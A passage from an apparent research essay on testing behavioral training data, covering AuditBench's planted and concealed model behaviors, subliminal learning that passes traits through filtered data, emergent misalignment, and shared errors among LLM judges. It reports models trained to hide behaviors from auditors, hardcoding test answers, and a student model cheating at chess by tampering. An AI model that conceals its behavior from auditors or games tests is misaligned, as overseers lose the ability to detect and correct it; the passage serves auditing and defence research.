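The results for training data are the most relevant here. Mutants made before training were still the best match for 15 of the 19 CleanML faults by coupling and 14 by overlap, but both measures were lower than for program faults, and overlap stayed below 0.4. The researchers think existing mutations are too crude to reproduce real data problems such as duplicates, missing values and inconsistent entries.

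Some of the 86 comparisons revealed almost nothing because the task was too easy. On one synthetic dataset, nearly all the mutants matched the original's perfect accuracy. The researchers recommend checking, before making any mutants, that an evaluation can detect a difference. An evaluation of the dosage clause that asks only about ordinary members of the public would have this problem, because a model that trusts nurses would get a perfect score.

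Realistic mutants also take longer to produce. The study cites two earlier comparisons, one in which a tool that alters trained models produced mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, and another in which mutation after training was about 150 times faster than mutation before it. Most of the difference is the time spent retraining.

### From small classifiers to language models

The statistical definition of a kill should also apply to finetuning, since it requires only that results vary between training runs. The main practical difficulty is the number of models to finetune. Testing six mutants with 20 runs each, plus 20 normal runs, would require 140. Using five runs for each mutant and five normal runs would require 35, which is realistic for a small model but probably not for a frontier one.

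The advantage of mutants made before training also seems likely to apply to behavioral data. Faults in this data enter before training, so an error planted there goes through the same training process as a real fault. Random changes to a model's weights have little in common with a data fault such as a template that teaches the model to trust nurses.

We can infer very little about language models from these numbers. The models in the realism study had between 3 and 29 layers and classified inputs that each had one correct label. A language model starts finetuning with existing habits, which might cancel or amplify a fault. Its answers also need a judge, whose errors add to the variation between runs. The data faults also differed in kind. A missing value in a table mostly adds noise, but 500 fluent answers that trust nurses train the model to follow a consistent wrong rule.

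Putting the mutated clause in a model's system prompt and running the final evaluation on that model would take less compute than training. The fault would be constructed rather than learned, so this method has the same weakness as changing a trained model's weights, because a model following an instruction may behave differently from one that has learned a habit. If the evaluation can't detect a model explicitly told to believe nurses, it probably won't detect one that learned to do so from a few hundred records. Detecting the prompted model is much weaker evidence that the evaluation works, since the prompted fault may be unusually blatant.

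### Models with planted behaviors

The closest thing to large-scale mutation testing of language models is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for alignment auditing, which means searching a model for hidden or unintended behavior. The researchers planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B and measured how often an automated investigator could identify them. The behaviors include flattering the user, quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hardcoding answers to programming tests.

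The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. One set of models trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other trained on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior. Both sets often confessed to the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it, using either examples of good concealment alone or a method that also penalized examples of confession. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two planting methods and two concealment methods produced 56 models.

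The researchers then confirmed that every model showed its behavior more often than the original Llama did, which rules out mutants that never acquired their fault.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, sometimes with an additional tool, and finished with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. If any guess was right, according to a language model that compared it with the true behavior, the run counted as a success. There were 16 runs for each model and tool, and the average success rates work rather like mutation scores for the auditing methods:

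| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion with automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's next message, with automatically written prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool made the investigator perform worse. The altered models often reported problems they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

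One behavior, called contextual optimism, resembles the mutant that trusts nurses. The model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat, presumably because it seldom claimed to work there. When it used a tool that made the model write users' messages, some of those users mentioned Anthropic. The investigator followed that clue and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An evaluation of the dosage clause would similarly miss the nurse mutant if none of its simulated users claimed a profession.

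AuditBench also provides good evidence against assuming that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. The easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviors, but the investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest group was trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training, while the hardest was trained on conversations and had the stronger version. If an audit found ten real problems, the first rate would imply that about 19 existed and the second about 45.

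Those two groups differ in both planting and concealment, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planting alone. With ordinary chat and the same weaker concealment training, the rates were about 40% for documents and 34% for conversations, a much smaller difference. The ranking of tools also changed. On the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who chose an auditing tool using only the easy models could therefore pick one that does worse than ordinary chat on the hard ones. For behavioral data, it would be safer to plant each fault in several ways, such as through conversations, preference pairs and documents.

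The benchmark has some gaps as a mutation test. The investigator gets ten guesses per run with no penalty for wrong ones, so a high success rate doesn't show that an auditor would avoid flagging a normal model. The concealment training also makes the task harder than most data faults would, because a model that has accidentally learned to trust nurses hasn't been trained to hide it. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviors planted by narrow finetuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely from ordinary training.

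## Where the comparison between data and code fails

Engineers developed property-based, metamorphic and mutation testing for programs. A developer who uses them on training data assumes that data resembles code in the ways that make testing work. As an argument, the assumption has four premises:

| Premise | In a program | In the dosage data |
|---|---|---|
| The artifact fixes the behavior | The same code gives the same output for the same input | The same records produce a model that follows the clause |
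| A fault is visible in the artifact | Someone can point to the wrong line | Someone can point to the records that trust unverified nurses |
| Parts that are correct add up to a correct whole | Functions that work separately also work together | Records that each obey the clause teach the clause |
| The tests are independent of what they test | The expected result comes from outside the program | The judge does not share the generator's mistakes |

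If all four are true, a dataset that passes good checks should produce a model that behaves well. Nobody appears to have defended the argument in this form, but a developer who trusts a model because its training data passed every check relies on it.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from text that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, describe the original experiment, which runs as follows:

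1. The researchers give a model a system prompt saying that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as a continuation of a list of numbers.
3. They filter the answers, removing anything that refers to owls.
4. They take the original model, without the system prompt, and finetune it on the remaining numbers. This model is the student.
5. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

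Students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Teachers finetuned to be broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through lists of numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) describes a theorem from the original work that suggests why this happens. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the output is about. Roughly, the changes that make the student's numbers more like the teacher's also make the rest of its behavior more like the teacher's.

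### Paraphrases that keep their meaning

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose. They used GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. In the system prompt, they told the teacher that it loved dolphins, and they had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as how microscopes work. An LLM judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness, and they kept only those above 0.95. They also removed any that contained words related to dolphins. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted.

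Training on 10,000 of these paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, compared with training on paraphrases by a teacher with no system prompt.

The researchers then had the teacher paraphrase sentences that contradicted its preference, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. When the neutral teacher paraphrased the same sentences, its student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the effect.

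The results varied by animal. Eagles gained 11 to 13 points, elephants and wolves gained 2 to 3, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. The checks that the paraphrases were faithful also relied mostly on language models.

This is still close to a worst case for a tester. A faithful paraphrase satisfies the simplest metamorphic relation, and every record passes a check on its content. The dolphin lover's data and the neutral data would get nearly the same results on those checks, but training on them produces different models.

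In the dosage pipeline, a generator that tends to trust self-described nurses might pass on that tendency through records written for an unrelated clause. Trusting nurses is a more complicated trait than liking dolphins, and nobody appears to have tested whether it transfers this way.

### Other tasks and more complicated traits

Egan and colleagues found subliminal learning in eight further tasks with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five tasks involved continuing lists of words, such as names or minerals, two involved reasoning, and one involved summarizing news stories. Some preferences transferred much better than others. Students acquired a preference for whales from news summaries almost 100% of the time, but they acquired no preference for giraffes.

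On the two reasoning tasks, the standard test questions revealed little of the preference. It became clearer when the researchers added a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so an evaluation can miss a trait if its questions look too different from the training data.

An evaluation can also miss transfer by testing for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the probability of each possible answer to questions like "What's your favorite color?" In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

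In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the dosage clause. They finetuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names, so it had partly learned both the behavior and the condition that triggers it.

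In another experiment, they steered a teacher model to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. A student model trained on numbers the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

In both experiments, however, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. Most behavioral datasets store only the text, which contains much less information. Transfer through text alone was less reliable. It raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to between 44.1% and 59.8%, depending on which layers the researchers trained. But when the teacher's skill was predicting the output of an arbitrary mathematical function, the student learned only the format of the answers.

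### What carries the trait

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a system prompt about loving an animal acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect.

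The signal that lets numbers convey this vector appears to depend on accidental connections inside the model, which the teacher and student share. If it depended on meaning, a careful reader could find the link. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) tested this explanation by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken a signal that depends on meaning, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

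The two groups disagree about some of the mechanism. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference, and not when they had used a system prompt.

Part of the signal may be measurable by counting, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recorded how often a biased teacher used each number, then generated random lists with the same frequencies. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small models without chat training, and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another family. Earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

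A developer who compared the biased teacher's lists with those of an unbiased copy could therefore notice that some numbers were too common. But the developer could not tell from the numbers that the trait was a love of owls. To find that out, the developer would have to test the student or use a model to read the data.

The same mechanism might sometimes help developers. Kutasov and colleagues' best honeypot data came from a model whose system prompt described values. Researchers also make teachers for subliminal learning this way. If the model that wrote the responses shared a base model with the student, some of the improvement may have come from signals that no reader could find in the text. This is speculation, but worth testing with a generator from another model family.

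### When the teacher and student are different models

Most demonstrations of subliminal learning use the same base model for teacher and student. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example of what happens when the base models differ. A Qwen model with a system prompt about loving cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same sequences named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000.

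This is also evidence that data alone does not fix behavior, since the same records had very different effects on two models.

Tang and colleagues studied the question more systematically by training thousands of small students on numbers. They counted how many showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control student did:

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median gain among those students |
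|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is usually much weaker without one. Exceptions include a gain of 61 points between two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order.

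Traits may pass between model families more easily through prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through filtered text. Gisler and colleagues report that the filtered text in one of these studies still contained associations with the trait, so a better content check might have caught them.

A student model can even pick up misalignment from its teacher without training on any text the teacher wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), the student wrote its own responses to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher scored how likely each token was. Misalignment transferred more strongly than in ordinary finetuning on the teacher's responses. The prompts affected how much misalignment transferred, but the teacher determined which kinds of task it affected most. A developer who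 inspected only the text could therefore miss the source of the misalignment.

### The goblins

Training examples can each be correct and still produce a model that behaves incorrectly. Google DeepMind's examples of asking for clarification were reasonable, but the model trained on them asked for clarification even when given "What is 1+1?"

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. A single "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more.

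The investigators first noticed that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. They then examined the reward OpenAI had used to train that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem.

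OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs as finetuning data reinforced the habit, and it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5. It did not measure how much the reuse contributed.

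GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. The company removed the reward, filtered creature words from its training data, and added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the remaining mentions of goblins.

Checking one record at a time would not have caught this, because a single use of "goblin" breaks no rule. Counting words across the whole dataset might have caught it, but only with a lot of data. Suppose "goblin" normally appears in one of every 10,000 records. A dataset of 50,000 records would contain about 5 uses, and about 14 after a 175% increase. About one in 1,400 equally rare words would reach that count by chance, so a check of 20,000 such words would give about 14 false alarms. With 5 million records, the count would rise from about 500 to 1,375, which would practically never happen by chance.

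Testing the reward directly would probably have been easier. A reward is a kind of judge, so a tester could replace a plain metaphor with one about goblins and check that the score stays about the same. But someone would have to think of goblins, or have a model propose many harmless substitutions. OpenAI's list of overused words also included raccoons and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

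### Emergent misalignment

Faults in one part of a dataset can also affect behavior that seems unrelated. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that finetuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. This effect, in which finetuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general, is called emergent misalignment.

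Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that answers in that study were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Nadaf also reports that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

This experiment contradicts the idea that a fault affects only its own part of the system. Insecure code is still a fault, though, so a good filter could remove it. Harmless examples can sometimes have the same effect, which is a clearer problem for checks on individual records. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that produced emergent misalignment using unusual aesthetic preferences and facts that hinted at a particular person's identity.

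Training on insecure code does not reliably make models misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping early often prevented it.

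Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 datasets, including bad advice as well as insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on topics outside the training data. Their score shows how much of the remaining room for bad behavior the finetuning used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For example, a model whose bad answers rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. Averaged over all datasets and behaviors, the models' scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Control datasets that paired the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect.

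The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral also became less capable, which may explain part of its score. The training method left much of Qwen3.8-27B unchanged, which may be why it seemed immune. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one training run.

Their results for insecure code help reconcile the two studies. On the original eight questions, the models gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that smaller models rarely showed the effect. But the models scored 0.18 for discrimination, so the usual evaluation would have missed a real change.

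Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nadaf argues that finetuning activates a reckless persona already present in the model. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, he found a small set of internal directions that distinguished reckless from careful speakers. Blocking them during training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, blocking the directions he had identified also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior.

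Other work also suggests that the starting model matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a set of questions before finetuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterward.

Superficial features of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but a difference in response length explained most of the recovery. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could become misaligned again.

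Askin and colleagues trained models on bad examples from three topics and four tasks, and found that misalignment spread more easily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. A developer who trained a model on bad medical advice, such as faulty dosages, might therefore find more damage in its advice about money than in its summaries of medical articles.

### When one model family writes, judges and tests

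Many pipelines do little to keep their tests independent. In SIGMA, for instance, one model wrote and graded the answers it was then trained on. If such a model misreads the dosage clause, it can write a wrong answer and then approve it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

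The problem can also affect the final evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favored models trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model. *PADMÉ* offers some contrary evidence. It tested three models on their own outputs and on others', and only one judged its own more accurately. Differences in difficulty accounted for most of the gaps in accuracy.

Shared errors make a filter worse in a way that its pass rate can hide. Take the earlier judge, which catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good records. Now suppose that 600 of the 1,000 violations in the dosage data come from a misreading that the judge shares, and that it catches only 10% of those:

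| | Judge's errors are unrelated to the generator's | Judge shares the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 380 |
| Violations left in the data | 200 | 620 |
| Records that pass | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| Estimated violation rate before filtering | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The pass rate goes up even though the filter leaves three times as many violations. Correcting for the judge's known error rates doesn't solve the problem, because its 80% detection rate was measured on other violations. The corrected estimate of the violation rate is 0.9%, but the true rate is 2%.

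The final evaluation can repeat the mistake. If the trained model trusts unverified nurses in 30% of tests, and an evaluator with the same misreading notices only a tenth of these failures, the reported failure rate will be 3%.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on pairs of responses with known preferences. The average correlation between two judges' errors was ρ = 0.206. They estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as:

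n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

This describes how much independent information the panel provides, not how accurate its majority vote is.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much either. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each 91% to 93% accurate. If two judges each have an error rate e, the chance that both are wrong is:

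e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. If each judge has an error rate of 8%, both are wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

A panel that combined frontier models with weaker open ones had more varied errors. Its majority vote was better than the three frontier judges' on one dataset (71.3% against 68.0%) but worse on another (91.5% against 93.3%). Even a different type of judge may not make independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialized decision models and ordinary LLM judges tended to make the same ones.

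These studies mostly measured general judging, not compliance with a behavioral specification, so developers should assume neither the same correlations nor independence for the dosage clause.

### What survives of each premise

Ordinary software has many of these problems too. Flaky tests pass on some runs and fail on others, even when the code has not changed. A program's behavior depends on its compiler, libraries and hardware. Two functions can each work correctly alone but fail together, for example when one returns a dose in milligrams and the other expects grams.

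Software engineers handle a program's dependence on its environment by recording the environment and fixing the software versions. A developer can similarly fix the base model and training settings, then repeat the training several times. The premise that the artifact determines the behavior then holds in a weaker form, which is that a dataset tends to produce a certain range of behavior in one model. A new base model requires new tests. This dependence on the base model is a more serious limitation than environment dependence is for most programs, since the same 13 datasets had a large effect on Ministral and almost none on Qwen3.8-27B.

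Code can have hidden faults too. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that could insert a backdoor into a program without leaving a trace in the source code. Developers can partly address this problem by knowing where their tools came from. For synthetic data, Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping provenance records and testing the generating model for unwanted traits. A useful record would include the model's exact version and its full system prompt. The developer could also ask the generator the nurse's question without showing it the clause, to see how it answers by default.

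Using a generator from another model family should reduce subliminal transfer, although the generator can still write faulty answers. It would also rule out methods like SpecAlign, in which the model being trained writes its own preferred responses. Provenance records don't reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for. Inspecting the records can therefore prove that a dataset has a fault, but not that it is safe. Inspection is still worthwhile because many real faults are visible, including UltraFeedback's reversed ratings and the dataset that Anthropic left out.

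Correct parts don't always make a correct whole, in programs or in data. Software engineers address this with integration tests, which run the parts together. Checking properties of the whole dataset partly serves the same purpose and can catch too many mentions of goblins or a missing case. But these checks can't show how the records will interact during training, so the developer also has to test the trained model, including on tasks that don't appear in the data.

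Independence is the premise that developers can do most to restore. They can check simple rules with code, set labels before a model writes the text, and have people grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. They also have to avoid training on near-copies of the evaluation or relaxing the criteria to suit the outputs. Finally, they can compare the judge's catch rates on planted and real violations. A much lower rate on the real ones may mean that the judge and the generator share a blind spot.

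## Predicting and measuring what a dataset teaches a model

What a dataset teaches depends on the model as well as the data, so a check that never uses the model can only give a guess. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that was found, after deployment, to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left the data out when it trained the next version.

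A developer could look for such an effect earlier in two ways. One is to pass the data through the model before finetuning and use the model's internal activity to predict what training will change. The other is to train the model, or a stand-in that needs less compute, and measure its behavior. Prediction takes much less compute and can sometimes identify the responsible records, but the developer has to train a model to observe the effect itself.

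### How well readers do

The simplest way to predict what a dataset teaches a model is to read it. Ye and colleagues tested this on 6,575 small datasets that each look fairly ordinary but change a model's behavior on some other subject. They found the datasets with an automated search, which finetuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 150 examples at a time and kept the sets that increased one of eight target behaviors. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers, but the model finetuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

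They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the behavior that each one caused. The researchers were right in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets raised several of the eight behaviors and any of those counted as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials. It picked the search's target behavior 57% of the time, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for guessing.

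An LLM reader is therefore worth using, but this test made the task easier by listing the eight possible answers. When another model made four guesses without a list, all four missed the target for 19% of the datasets. However, the search favored datasets that were hard for language models to predict, so ordinary data may be easier.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses inside the model

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire instead use the model's internal activity to forecast what training on a set of preference pairs will amplify (*Anatomy of Post-Training*, 2026).

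A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list is hard to interpret because one number can contribute to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features match something a person can name, such as a refusal or a web link. The autoencoder here had about 65,000 features, with around 128 active at a time.

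The main version of the method has six steps:

1. Run both responses in each pair through the model as it is before preference training. Record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups, which serve as the concepts.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response was chosen.
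4. Score each pair on each concept. Count the features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen response only, subtract those that are active in the rejected response only, and divide by the number of features in the concept.
5. For each topic and concept, subtract the average score outside the topic from the average inside it.
6. Keep the differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data, and rank them by size.

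For the dosage clause, suppose that ten features make up the concept "warnings about dose". In the pair about the nurse, four of them pass the threshold only in the chosen response and one passes only in the rejected response, so the pair scores (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If dosing pairs average 0.25 and all other pairs average 0.05, the difference is 0.20, so the forecast is that training will make the model warn more when it discusses doses. If a bug had swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the dosing pairs, their average would be −0.25, which would reveal the mistake.

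Chosen responses are often longer, so many features are more likely to appear in them whatever the topic. Subtracting the outside average adjusts for this. Step 3 ignores the preference labels because finding a preference within a topic would prove little if the labels had helped define the topics.

Whether a response should warn about doses depends on the prompt, so the first version of the method isn't enough to test the dosage clause. A second version starts from features of the prompt. It takes the prompts that most strongly express a concept and tests whether their chosen responses differ from their rejected ones in an unusual way. This could reveal that responses with warnings are chosen over those without, even when the operator has identified the users as clinicians.

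### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo models. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs. They sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, and compared the change in each concept with the forecast.

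The forecasts had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed. This is impressive for a method that does no training, but it doesn't mean the method can predict 90% of new behaviors or how often a model will break a rule. The same autoencoder measured both the forecast and the outcome. The prompts also came from the training data, so a model could still behave in ways the developer didn't expect on unfamiliar prompts.

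The version that starts from prompts had an R² of only 0.58. One reason is that many of its prompt groups each contain around 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. Examples of a single clause about medicine could easily be that rare in a general dataset.

The main method also needs a rejected response for comparison, which demonstrations and documents don't have. Bhalla and colleagues tried a variant of the method on demonstrations, but the R² figures apply only to preference pairs.

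### The faults in Dolci

The analysis found several lessons in Dolci that its makers probably didn't intend. Some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same work, these pairs often framed the request as fiction, and the chosen response complied while the rejected one refused. Preference training did weaken refusals of harmful requests in all four models tested, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The largest was trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci.

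Another group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive subjects. After training, the model included many more links in its answers, and manual inspection showed that nearly all were invented. A judge that rewards responses for looking well sourced could easily introduce the same fault into synthetic data.

A third fault was flattery. General tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, showed little change after training. But when users offered profound-sounding nonsense about physics, the trained model praised them, while the earlier version had replied neutrally. The forecast helped identify which prompts to test. It also turned up a cluster of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior nobody would have written an evaluation for.

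Finding a fault was easier than fixing it. The researchers tried removing the responsible data, changing the prompts or the model's internal activity during training, and reward shaping. In reward shaping, training subtracts a penalty for an unwanted concept:

adjusted reward = original reward − λ × concept score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages a concept instead. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently strengthened refusals of harmful requests without causing more refusals of harmless ones.

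Results were weaker for four faults tied to particular prompts: the physics flattery, the fan fiction, the invented links, and a tendency to recognize which benchmark a question came from. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the partial reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Deleting the fan fiction from the preference data did not stop training from amplifying it. The demonstrations from an earlier training stage contained a much larger cluster of the same material, so the preference data may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

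Fixes also had side effects. When the researchers targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as tables and emojis usually changed too, so a corrected dataset needs the same tests as the original.

### Traits planted in 5% of prompts

Bhalla and colleagues also planted five traits in the data, including formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins that was modeled on the real case at OpenAI. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the demonstration prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the preference prompts. The model trained on the goblin data mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of general benchmarks. The interventions greatly reduced most of the traits, although deleting individual tokens worked poorly for diffuse ones like overconfidence.

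The experiment is better evidence that Goodfire can fix a known fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire describes it as proof of both. This is because the researchers knew each trait in advance and used separate examples of it to locate the matching direction in the model's internal activity. In a fairer test of discovery, one team would plant the faults and another would look for them and count how many it found, as in mutation testing. A fault in 5% of prompts is also about 50 times as common as many of the prompt groups in Dolci.

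Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a commercial platform for designing models, so it has a financial interest in favorable results. The Dolci data is public, so other groups can check the findings.

### Simulating training with an average

Subliminal learning is a harder challenge for prediction because the text may contain nothing suspicious. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the general problem Data2Behavior: given a dataset and a model, predict the unintended behavior before training. Their method imitates the effect of the data without changing the model's weights:

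1. Run each training example through the model and record its internal activity at the last token.
2. Average this activity over the dataset, separately for each layer.
3. Ask the model test questions while adding the average, multiplied by a strength α, to its activity at every layer.
4. Count how often the answers show the behavior.

For one layer, with a as the normal activity and h as the dataset's average, the changed activity is a + αh.

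The researchers tried this on data that appeared unrelated to pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City but was designed to make a model prefer them. A keyword search and GPT-4o both failed to detect any of the four biases. These are the rates at which Qwen3-14B named each one as its favorite:

| Favorite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
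| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted a rise in three of the four cases, so it can detect some faults that a reader would miss. It was much worse at predicting the size of the rise, forecasting about 12 to 13 percentage points for both pandas and Reagan when the actual rises were 17 points for pandas and 89 for Reagan.

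The rate for New York was predicted to rise, but it fell sharply. Training on ordinary control data also reduced this rate, to 0.8%, so finetuning itself probably caused most of the drop. Adding an average to the model's activity did not reproduce the drop.

Wang and colleagues also chose α by trying values from 0 to 8 and reporting the best result. A developer can't do this before training because the right answer isn't available yet. The choice strongly affects the prediction. With an average taken from four of the Reagan examples, the predicted rate was 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model started to produce nonsense.

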